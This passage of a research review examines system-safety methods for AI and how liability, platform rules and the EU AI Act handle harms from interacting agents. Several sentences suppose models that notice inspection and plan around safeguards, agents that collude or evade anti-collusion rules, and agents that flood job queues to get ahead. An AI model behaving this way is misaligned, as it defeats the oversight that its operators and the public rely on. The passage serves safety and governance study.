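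Researchers have since done much more work on the other two layers. Hackenburg and colleagues and Velez and colleagues measured how AI systems change people's opinions, and Assad and colleagues measured how pricing software affected German motorists. Developers' safety arguments have changed less. Weidinger and colleagues worked at Google DeepMind, but a year and a half after their paper, DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro still relied mainly on tests of the model's capabilities. Carlucci and colleagues found in 2026 that most frameworks for loss of control still concentrated on misaligned models.

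### Two critiques of technical AI safety

Some advocates of system safety think the whole field of AI safety has the wrong focus. In early 2025, 96 experts published the International AI Safety Report, which concentrates on technical ways to reduce the risks of general-purpose AI. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, objects that such work confuses safety with a model's reliability. The experts themselves wrote that existing tests often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world. They also mentioned system safety but left it out of their summary and recommendations.

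Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms. If safety depends on the setting, nobody can declare a model safe for every purpose. But the same is true of a computer or an electric motor, and people use both safely by analysing particular uses. The argument therefore better supports requiring a separate analysis for each high-stakes use than rejecting general-purpose models.

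In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) look for lessons in past disasters. (AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy.) When Boeing added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX airliner, it argued to regulators that the subsystem had already performed well in a military tanker. But the airliner's version differed in important ways that Boeing didn't explain to pilots, and fatal crashes followed. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, some people at NASA and its contractors knew that a rubber seal could fail in the cold, but the organisation didn't act on what they knew.

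Kroll and colleagues see similar problems in AI. Developers of a widely used American healthcare model wanted to find the sickest patients, and used the cost of each patient's care to measure illness. Less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same conditions, so the model underestimated how ill Black patients were. The developers had worried about bias but hadn't noticed that their choice of measure would introduce it.

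They recommend giving safety staff senior positions and rewarding employees who persistently criticise plans. The first idea has some experimental support, since some teams of AI agents became safer once they had a safety lead.

Past disasters are weaker evidence about which problems matter most. Kroll and colleagues say that rushed work, poor internal checks and a reluctance to hear bad news are widespread in the technology industry. If so, many companies have these problems without suffering a disaster. To find the most dangerous problems, researchers would need to compare organisations that had disasters with similar ones that didn't.

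Kroll and colleagues treat benchmarks and alignment as properties of a component, which are necessary but not enough to establish safety. That fits the pharmacy example. But they go too far when they also reject talk of risk "from AI" as such. Unlike a rubber seal, a capable model might work out when it is being inspected. If a component can plan how to get past the other safeguards, its goals affect the safety of the whole system.

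### Where should the analysis stop?

An analyst has to decide what belongs to the system. Leveson and Thomas recommend including the parts that the designers have some control over, so that the analysis leads to changes somebody can make. But this tends to exclude structural risks, because no single designer controls most of them. An analyst at one pharmacy, for instance, would have no reason to consider the wholesaler's midnight rush.

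Carlucci and colleagues limited their analysis to a single company. They acknowledge that this seems to understate the stakes, since society would bear the worst losses, but they feared that a wider analysis would be too unfocused to produce useful requirements. *Defining the methodological challenges and opportunities for an effective science*, a review of sociotechnical methods, also suggests that analysis becomes harder as it expands to include several interacting systems.

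People may also disagree about what counts as a loss. A patient in severe pain may prefer to risk liver damage, while the doctor considers the risk unacceptable. An analyst who never asks patients could diagram the system correctly and still protect them from the wrong loss. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that mathematics alone can't settle disputes about what counts as a loss. They want developers to give the people affected a way to object, and to treat objections as evidence that the design may be wrong.

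### How would anyone know that an analysis was wrong?

STPA is a worst-case method and doesn't produce probabilities. Carlucci and colleagues considered methods that do, but decided against using them to analyse loss of control because no catastrophic case has occurred, there is no agreed way to break such a case into steps, and tests of how models tend to behave are too immature. They also declined to rank their findings, because numbers without operational data would give a false impression of precision.

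This is honest, but it leaves a manager with a long list of hazards and no way to tell which to fix first. It also makes the analysis hard to refute. A year without an accident doesn't show that a hazard wasn't real, and an accident the analysts didn't foresee shows only that their list was incomplete. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) concede in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that no method can guarantee finding every hazard. Two competent teams may also produce different lists from the same documents.

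Researchers can still test the method itself by giving analysts a system that has had an accident, without telling them about the accident. Leveson and Thomas report that in some of these trials only STPA found the cause, and that in every comparison so far it had found all the causes that older methods found, and many more, at much lower cost. But they teach and promote the method, and other comparisons are less one-sided. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* cites two studies in which STPA covered the most important hazards of self-steering ships better than other methods. It also cites a study of automatic car brakes in which STPA, FRAM and two older methods each had strengths and weaknesses.

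Even the claim about cost is disputed. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes STPA as labour-intensive and treats its cost as the main obstacle to wider use. AI could do some of the work, but Carlucci and colleagues, who had a language model suggest causal scenarios, warn that this may have skewed which ones they considered. The developers of an AI tool for hazard analysis applied STPA to the tool itself and found that somebody could steer its conclusions by tampering with the description of the system, and that the tool could email a report before anyone had resolved the errors in it.

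Analysts can make their findings easier to check by turning them into predictions. The pharmacy could count how many packets of tablets it sends out between a patient's blood test and the result. If it finds none after several months, the scenario is probably wrong or very rare. Carlucci and colleagues suggest similar figures for AI companies, such as the time between an alarm and a response, the amount of AI-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to the security rules. They propose publishing only summaries and giving the details to an auditor in confidence, because the full figures could help an attacker.

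Evaluators have to collect such figures for as long as the system is in use, because people adapt to it. Patients who discover that the new agent replies instantly may start asking for tablets on the day of their test, even if few did so before. An analysis completed before the agent was introduced would underestimate the danger.

### Agents that plan and institutions that change

These methods come from industries in which the machines don't negotiate and the organisations change slowly. The table shows how well they work for analysing groups of AI agents and long-term changes in society.

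| Method | Interacting agents | Slow social change |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | Reveals missing links and conflicting instructions, but doesn't predict agents' choices | Gives a snapshot, unless analysts add a simulation |
| FRAM | Shows how ordinary variations combine, if nobody is evading the safeguards | Covers gradual change within an organisation |
| Three layers | Has no separate layer for a team of agents | Covers it, but often only after deployment |
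| Lessons from disasters | Come mostly from people and conventional machines | Show how organisations drift, where it ended badly |

An STPA diagram can include several controllers acting on the same process. Leveson and Thomas warn that each controller may assume another is handling a problem, a mistake that many of the teams of coding agents made. STPA also lets an analyst consider what happens if an agent ignores an order. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) discusses STPA alongside *information flow control*, a technique for restricting where data can go. If two agents could leak customer records only by working together, this technique could keep the records from the agent that sends messages outside the company.

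But a diagram doesn't show what agents will choose to do. An analyst who drew the two self-driving cars would notice that they share a road and can't communicate, but would need game theory to work out that both will take the autobahn. Discovering that nine real agents nearly always crowd onto the same server would take an experiment. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues leave systems with several agents, including collusion between them, out of their framework. The researchers also consider it an open question whether their approach would work for AI much more capable than people.

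FRAM's limit is narrower: it assumes that people and machines are doing their best in imperfect conditions. Goal alignment makes this assumption more reasonable within one organisation, since an aligned agent won't deliberately evade its own principal's safeguards. But it gives no such protection between organisations, where a shopkeeper's loyal agent may look for ways round a rule against collusion if the shopkeeper wants higher prices.

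Analysts can study slow changes by combining a control diagram with a simulation of how the system develops. Leveson (2003) did this for a public water system, covering the organisations and people involved as well as the equipment. A similar model of an AI company could track how growing trust in an agent reduces checking, which leads to fewer reported errors and then to more trust. Building such a model for a whole society would be much harder, because the modellers would have to guess how strongly each change affects the next.

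Another problem is that STPA's diagram puts the controllers with the most authority at the top and gives them the job of keeping everything below them safe. In the future that Kulveit and colleagues fear, a government might still have legal authority over AI companies while depending on them for its taxes, police and advice. An analyst could draw those dependencies and show that the government's orders had become unreliable. But the method's next step is to make some controller responsible for fixing the problem, and there might be nobody left who was both willing and able to do it.

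## Who can answer for risks that no single developer controls?

An analyst who finds a hazard usually assigns somebody to remove it. This is hard when the hazard comes from many organisations' agents at once, as on the town's busy Saturday night. But if all the restaurants take bookings through one website, the company that runs it can see which parties are holding two tables and limit each party to one. So somebody may still be able to answer for a risk that no developer controls, if they have the power to act and a reason to do so.

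### What each party can see and change

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government in August 2026, sorts deployments by how far the agents are under a common authority. A company that runs every agent can change any of them. If several companies send agents to a shared marketplace, each company can change only its own agents and relies on the marketplace's rules for protection from the others. On the open internet, where there may be no shared rules, a company is safest if it treats every unknown agent as a possible attacker and limits what its own agents can do.

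| | Can see | Can change | Has to do now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own model, in tests and partly in use | Every copy of its model | Assess its own model's risks, if the law covers it |
| Deployer | Its own agents and staff | Permissions, spending limits, human checks | Follow the developer's instructions and watch for problems |
| Platform operator | Every action on its platform, but not the reasons | Who may enter, how fast they act, what they can undo | Mostly what its contracts require |
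| Regulator | What companies report and what inspectors find | The rules, and the penalties for breaking them | Enforce laws written mainly for single systems |

Discussions among AI companies, academics and government institutes in Singapore in May 2026 led to ten principles for managing AI agents. One, *multi-agent stability*, concerns failures that come from interaction between agents rather than from any single agent. Under this principle, developers should set rules for how agents delegate work and share information, and work out how an error could spread. Deployers should test for behaviour that appears only when agents interact, even if each agent has passed its own tests.

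Two further jobs, designing controls for the whole system and testing across deployments that use the same models or tools, are "shared", but the principle doesn't specify who should do them. This can lead to the diffusion of responsibility seen in teams of coding agents. The principle on record-keeping is more definite, as it requires whoever runs the software coordinating the agents to keep the records consistent across organisations.

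The platform operator is often the obvious candidate, but it oversees only its own platform. If a town's restaurants use three booking websites, a person can hold one table on each without breaking any website's rule. The operator also has its own interests. A marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale may earn more when sellers' agents keep prices high, so it has little reason to look for collusion.

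### Tying an agent to its owner

An *agent identifier* works like a car's number plate. The owner proves who they are to an issuer, which gives the agent a digital credential that others can check but can't easily forge. When the agent books a table, the website checks the credential and stores it with the booking. If something goes wrong, an investigator can follow the record to the issuer and from there to the owner. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) calls this link between agent and owner *identity binding*, and points out that the owner's identity doesn't have to be public.

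*How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a hypothetical intrusion into a computer network by an agent logged as "Claude 6.1-Agent". From that name, the victim can learn which company made the model, but not who sent the agent. A court would need to know who sent it before considering whether anybody was careless.

Other parties also need to know what an agent has permission to do. In an example from the Gradient Institute, a company mistakenly lets its purchasing agent spend up to $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000 partway through several days of negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The seller knew whose agent it was dealing with, but not that the agent's authority had changed. The agent should have checked again before committing, and a cooling-off period would have given the company time to cancel.

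An investigator has to combine two companies' records to reconstruct what happened between them. Each company can sign its own records so that later changes can be detected, but a signature proves only that the company vouches for the record, not that the record was true when it was signed.

Identifiers already work in some places. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets some bank customers authorise an agent to buy things, and the shop and both banks can tell that an agent made the purchase. This is relatively easy for a card network, because banks have already checked who their customers are. Elsewhere, nobody has done these checks. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. The Gradient Institute finds that the technical standards for identifying agents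 on the open internet are mature, but there is no widely trusted issuer. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to say whether such schemes would work at scale, and evidence that they reduce harm is still missing.

Good records don't always reveal the cause of a failure either. Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* cites a 2025 study in which the best AI method identified the agent responsible for a failed task 53.5 per cent of the time, and the exact step 14.2 per cent of the time. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the failures and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of them. Today's models would probably do better. But if a thousand agents overcrowd a restaurant by all choosing it at once, even a perfect record will list each agent's owner without showing that any of them did something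 wrong.

### Rules that shape what agents do

A platform can change agents' behaviour without knowing who is to blame. In Anthropic's experiment with job queues, for example, agents flooded the system with requests to get ahead of each other. If the system had chosen among the waiting agents by lottery, with one ticket each, the extra requests would have gained them nothing.

Such a limit has to apply to each owner rather than each agent, or people will start more agents to get around it. Using many false identities to gain influence is called a *Sybil attack*. The figures from Moltbook work out at about 88 agents per known owner, so a lottery with one ticket per agent would give the average owner 88 tickets. Fair limits therefore depend on identifiers, or something else hard to duplicate, such as a payment card.

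Reputation systems have the same weakness. An agent dealing with a stranger can look up how the stranger treated others, but a dishonest owner can register many agents that praise each other. Language models that summarise agents' reports about each other also tend to give praise too much weight. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* concludes that no reputation system now in use both resists false identities and gives agents a reason to report bad experiences.

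Dispute procedures set out who arbitrates, what counts as evidence and how long the parties have to cancel a deal. They suit cases like the purchase above the spending limit, where two known parties disagree about a reversible transaction. They help much less with tables left empty on a Saturday night, because an arbitrator can't fill them afterwards.

For faster failures, a platform can use *circuit breakers*, which slow or stop activity when too many agents act in the same way, as stock exchanges do when prices fall sharply. The trigger should be secret, or agents may learn to stay just below it. A circuit breaker on one platform can't stop a failure that spreads through several. An operator that tried to halt them all might have no legal protection if customers who lost money sued.

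The best evidence for platform rules comes from simulations. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) cites work which found that instructing agents not to collude may fail when they gain from colluding, but that rules enforced by an outside system as the agents run can reduce collusion. Similarly, agents in the group-booking experiment did better once the system refused payment until they had read their messages. Studies of people sharing natural resources have also found that monitoring, enforceable quotas and gradually increasing penalties can stop users from exhausting them. Quotas need enforcement because an agent that voluntarily takes less leaves more for those that don't.

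### Testing a whole population

The most direct way to find out how different companies' agents behave together is to run them in the same simulated town for a few hundred simulated Saturdays. Each company would supply its agent, and the organiser would count double bookings and empty tables. Companies that can't arrange this can imitate their rivals' agents, but the results then depend on how closely the imitations match the real agents.

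Testing AI systems together can reveal problems that testing them separately misses. Nugteren cites an experiment in which two models working together produced software with security holes in 43 per cent of cases, compared with under 3 per cent when each worked alone. The experiment studied attackers who combine models on purpose, so it doesn't show how often ordinary users' agents would cause such problems.

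Testing every combination of agents is impossible. If twenty companies each have one agent, those agents can form 190 pairs and more than a million groups. Nugteren suggests testing agents in different kinds of situations instead, such as when they face competitive pressure, conflicting instructions or partners with different goals.

Pierucci and colleagues propose a method for finding the causes of a collective harm:

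1. Choose a harm, such as agents all crowding onto the same option.
2. Guess which details of their interaction could produce it.
3. Build a simulation with those details and see whether the harm appears.
4. Change the details to find out what prevents it.
5. Compare the simulation with data from real use.

They applied this to agents reading a simulated news feed, varying each item's displayed like count and position to find out what made the agents converge on the same items. A booking website could use the method to decide whether to show agents how busy each restaurant is.

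Comparing test results with real use is the hardest part, and Pierucci and colleagues call validation the central problem for simulations built on language models. A simulation can produce the right pattern for the wrong reason, and the platforms that hold the real data may not want to share it. Results also go out of date, since an agent that did well against a handful of rivals in a test may face dozens six months later. So far, there is evidence that joint testing can find failures, but not that it prevents them in real markets.

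### When nobody did anything wrong

Somebody may still have to pay for the harm that these measures don't prevent. Suppose five companies have each supplied agents to 30 households on the same local electricity network, and each agent charges its household's electric car at the lowest price. The cheap rate lasts from midnight until five, and each car needs an hour of charging. The network can charge only 100 cars at once. One night all 150 cars start charging at midnight, the power fails, and a neighbour loses a freezer full of food.

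Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's action. Whichever household the neighbour sues, the harm would have happened anyway, as with any structural risk. Each company can make the same defence, because there would still have been 120 cars without it.

Courts sometimes relax this test. Some women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken couldn't find out who had made the pills, so in 1980 California's highest court let them claim compensation from the drug's makers in proportion to each company's market share. But the drug itself was harmful, whereas each charging agent did something harmless and useful.

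Agency law, product liability and duties on platforms would deal with the power cut differently:

- *Agency law* can make each household answer for what its agent does with its authority. This works well when one agent does something wrong, but charging a car at midnight isn't wrong.
- *Product liability* makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product, even if the manufacturer was careful. The neighbour could argue that a charging agent is defective if it always starts on the hour. This treats all of a company's copies as one design, so it would work well if one company had supplied all 150 agents. With five suppliers, the neighbour would also have to persuade a court to hold them responsible together.
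- *A duty on the platform* would make the network operator limit how many cars charge at once. The neighbour would only have to show that the operator had failed to do so, not which car caused the power cut.

The platform duty seems to fit best. Once an operator has the power to limit charging, one party could have prevented the harm, so the risk is no longer structural in the strict sense. A law can therefore turn some structural risks into ordinary ones by giving somebody the power and the duty to prevent them. This doesn't help where there is no operator, as between two governments with nuclear weapons.

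### New law, or better use of the old?

Kolt argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways of controlling human agents, may not work for AI agents that act at enormous speed and scale and make decisions people can't interpret. He concludes that society needs new technical and legal infrastructure to include more people's interests, make agents' activity visible and assign liability.

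Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, are more optimistic. They expect existing technical and legal governance to be enough if alignment keeps improving. They regard AI agents as software and object to governing them as if they were employees. They would use agency law to identify harms and engineering to avoid them. Much of this engineering can be done at the API, the interface through which one program sends requests to another. For example, a pizza company's API can refuse an agent's order for a thousand pizzas, whatever the agent's reasons for placing it. They also want developers to train agents in the duty of loyalty that human agents owe, and to make agents explain themselves so that users can prevent or correct mistakes.

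Existing law seems adequate when one company's agent makes a mistake. Air Canada was liable for a price that its chatbot had promised a customer, even though the airline didn't want to honour it. *AI Identity* (2026) states that no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous agents, but a court may not need a special one to decide such a case.

The power cut is harder for Desai and Riedl's approach to handle, because a more loyal agent would still charge its owner's car at the cheapest time. An API could prevent the power cut by blocking the hundred-and-first car from charging, but the network operator would have to install it and pay for it. Desai and Riedl have identified a good tool, but Kolt is probably right that somebody needs a legal duty to use it in cases like this.

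### Does the European Union's AI Act reach these harms?

The EU's AI Act is a good test because it is the most comprehensive AI law. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that the Act's general definitions cover agents, although they aren't a separate category. It calls this view preliminary.

The strictest duties apply only to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in education or the courts, and won't take effect until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Many agents fall outside this category, probably including one that charges a car. Under draft guidelines the Commission published in May 2026, components that together influence one high-risk decision count as one system. Nugteren welcomes this but points out that it doesn't cover risks that arise between separately controlled agents.

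A voluntary code of practice sets out how the makers of general-purpose models can comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, its safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) applies to models, not whole AI systems, though companies should consider the software that others are likely to build around their models. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, list four risks that these companies must always assess: mass-casualty weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies should also consider whether a model tends to collude or coordinate badly with other AI systems, which is the part of the code closest to the harms in question. But as Nugteren observes, tests of one model's tendencies can't detect patterns that exist only when models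 interact.

The Act does require providers of high-risk systems to analyse how their systems interact with others, but each provider sees only its own system's side of those interactions, and the Act has no mechanism for sharing what they find. Companies must also report a serious incident if they can establish a causal link to their system or model, but after a power cut like the one on the street, each of the five companies could honestly conclude that its own agents hadn't caused it. Even if they did report it, model makers would report to the EU's AI Office and providers of high-risk systems to national authorities, so perhaps nobody would combine the reports.

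Gardhouse and colleagues also find that the companies that make the tools agents use often fall outside the Act's main categories, and that the Act doesn't give people harmed by AI a right to sue. The AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025 for all its work. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the Office, or another central body, pool the information companies already have to provide. This first step would take few resources, but it can't reveal a pattern if no company has reported any part of it.

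Other laws cover some of the remaining harms. Nannini and Smith (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, note that agents' providers also face other laws, including the revised Product Liability Directive and the Digital Services Act. The directive counts software as a product, but doesn't compensate people for purely financial losses such as higher prices. The Digital Services Act makes very large platforms assess and reduce certain risks to society, such as the spread of illegal content. This shows that lawmakers can put a duty on a platform before anyone proves who caused a particular harm. Nugteren would leave cartel-like behaviour to competition law, but that law mainly targets agreements, so it may not reach tacit collusion.

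### What the remedies cost

Records that can trace every agent would also reveal a lot about the agents' owners, such as which doctors they see and which causes they support. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) reports that leading vendors of identity software register every agent to a verified person or organisation and let the operator monitor what it does. It describes an alternative, built as national infrastructure in China, that hides an owner's identity from the businesses the agent deals with and lets only a lawful authority discover it. This protects people from prying companies, but not from a government that abuses its authority. The design would be safer in a country where independent courts decide when officials may identify an owner.

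Platform rules give power to whoever writes them. A company that can exclude agents for bad behaviour can also exclude a rival's agent, or give its own agent the best tables. If each large supplier uses its own system of identifiers, customers may find it hard to switch suppliers. One platform for the whole town would catch more double bookings than three would, but the restaurants would have no other platform to use. Open technical standards and a right of appeal would limit this power while keeping the rules in place.

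Checks also take time and money. A cooling-off period delays honest deals as well as mistaken ones, and joint tests burden a small company more than a large one. But according to the guidance from the Singapore meeting, doubts about agents' reliability and security are already holding back their adoption, so some checks could speed it up.

The burden depends on the measure, and can be very small. The electricity network's operator could assign each car one of the five cheap hours at random. About 30 cars would then charge at a time, every owner would still pay the lowest price, and the operator wouldn't need to know anything about the owners.
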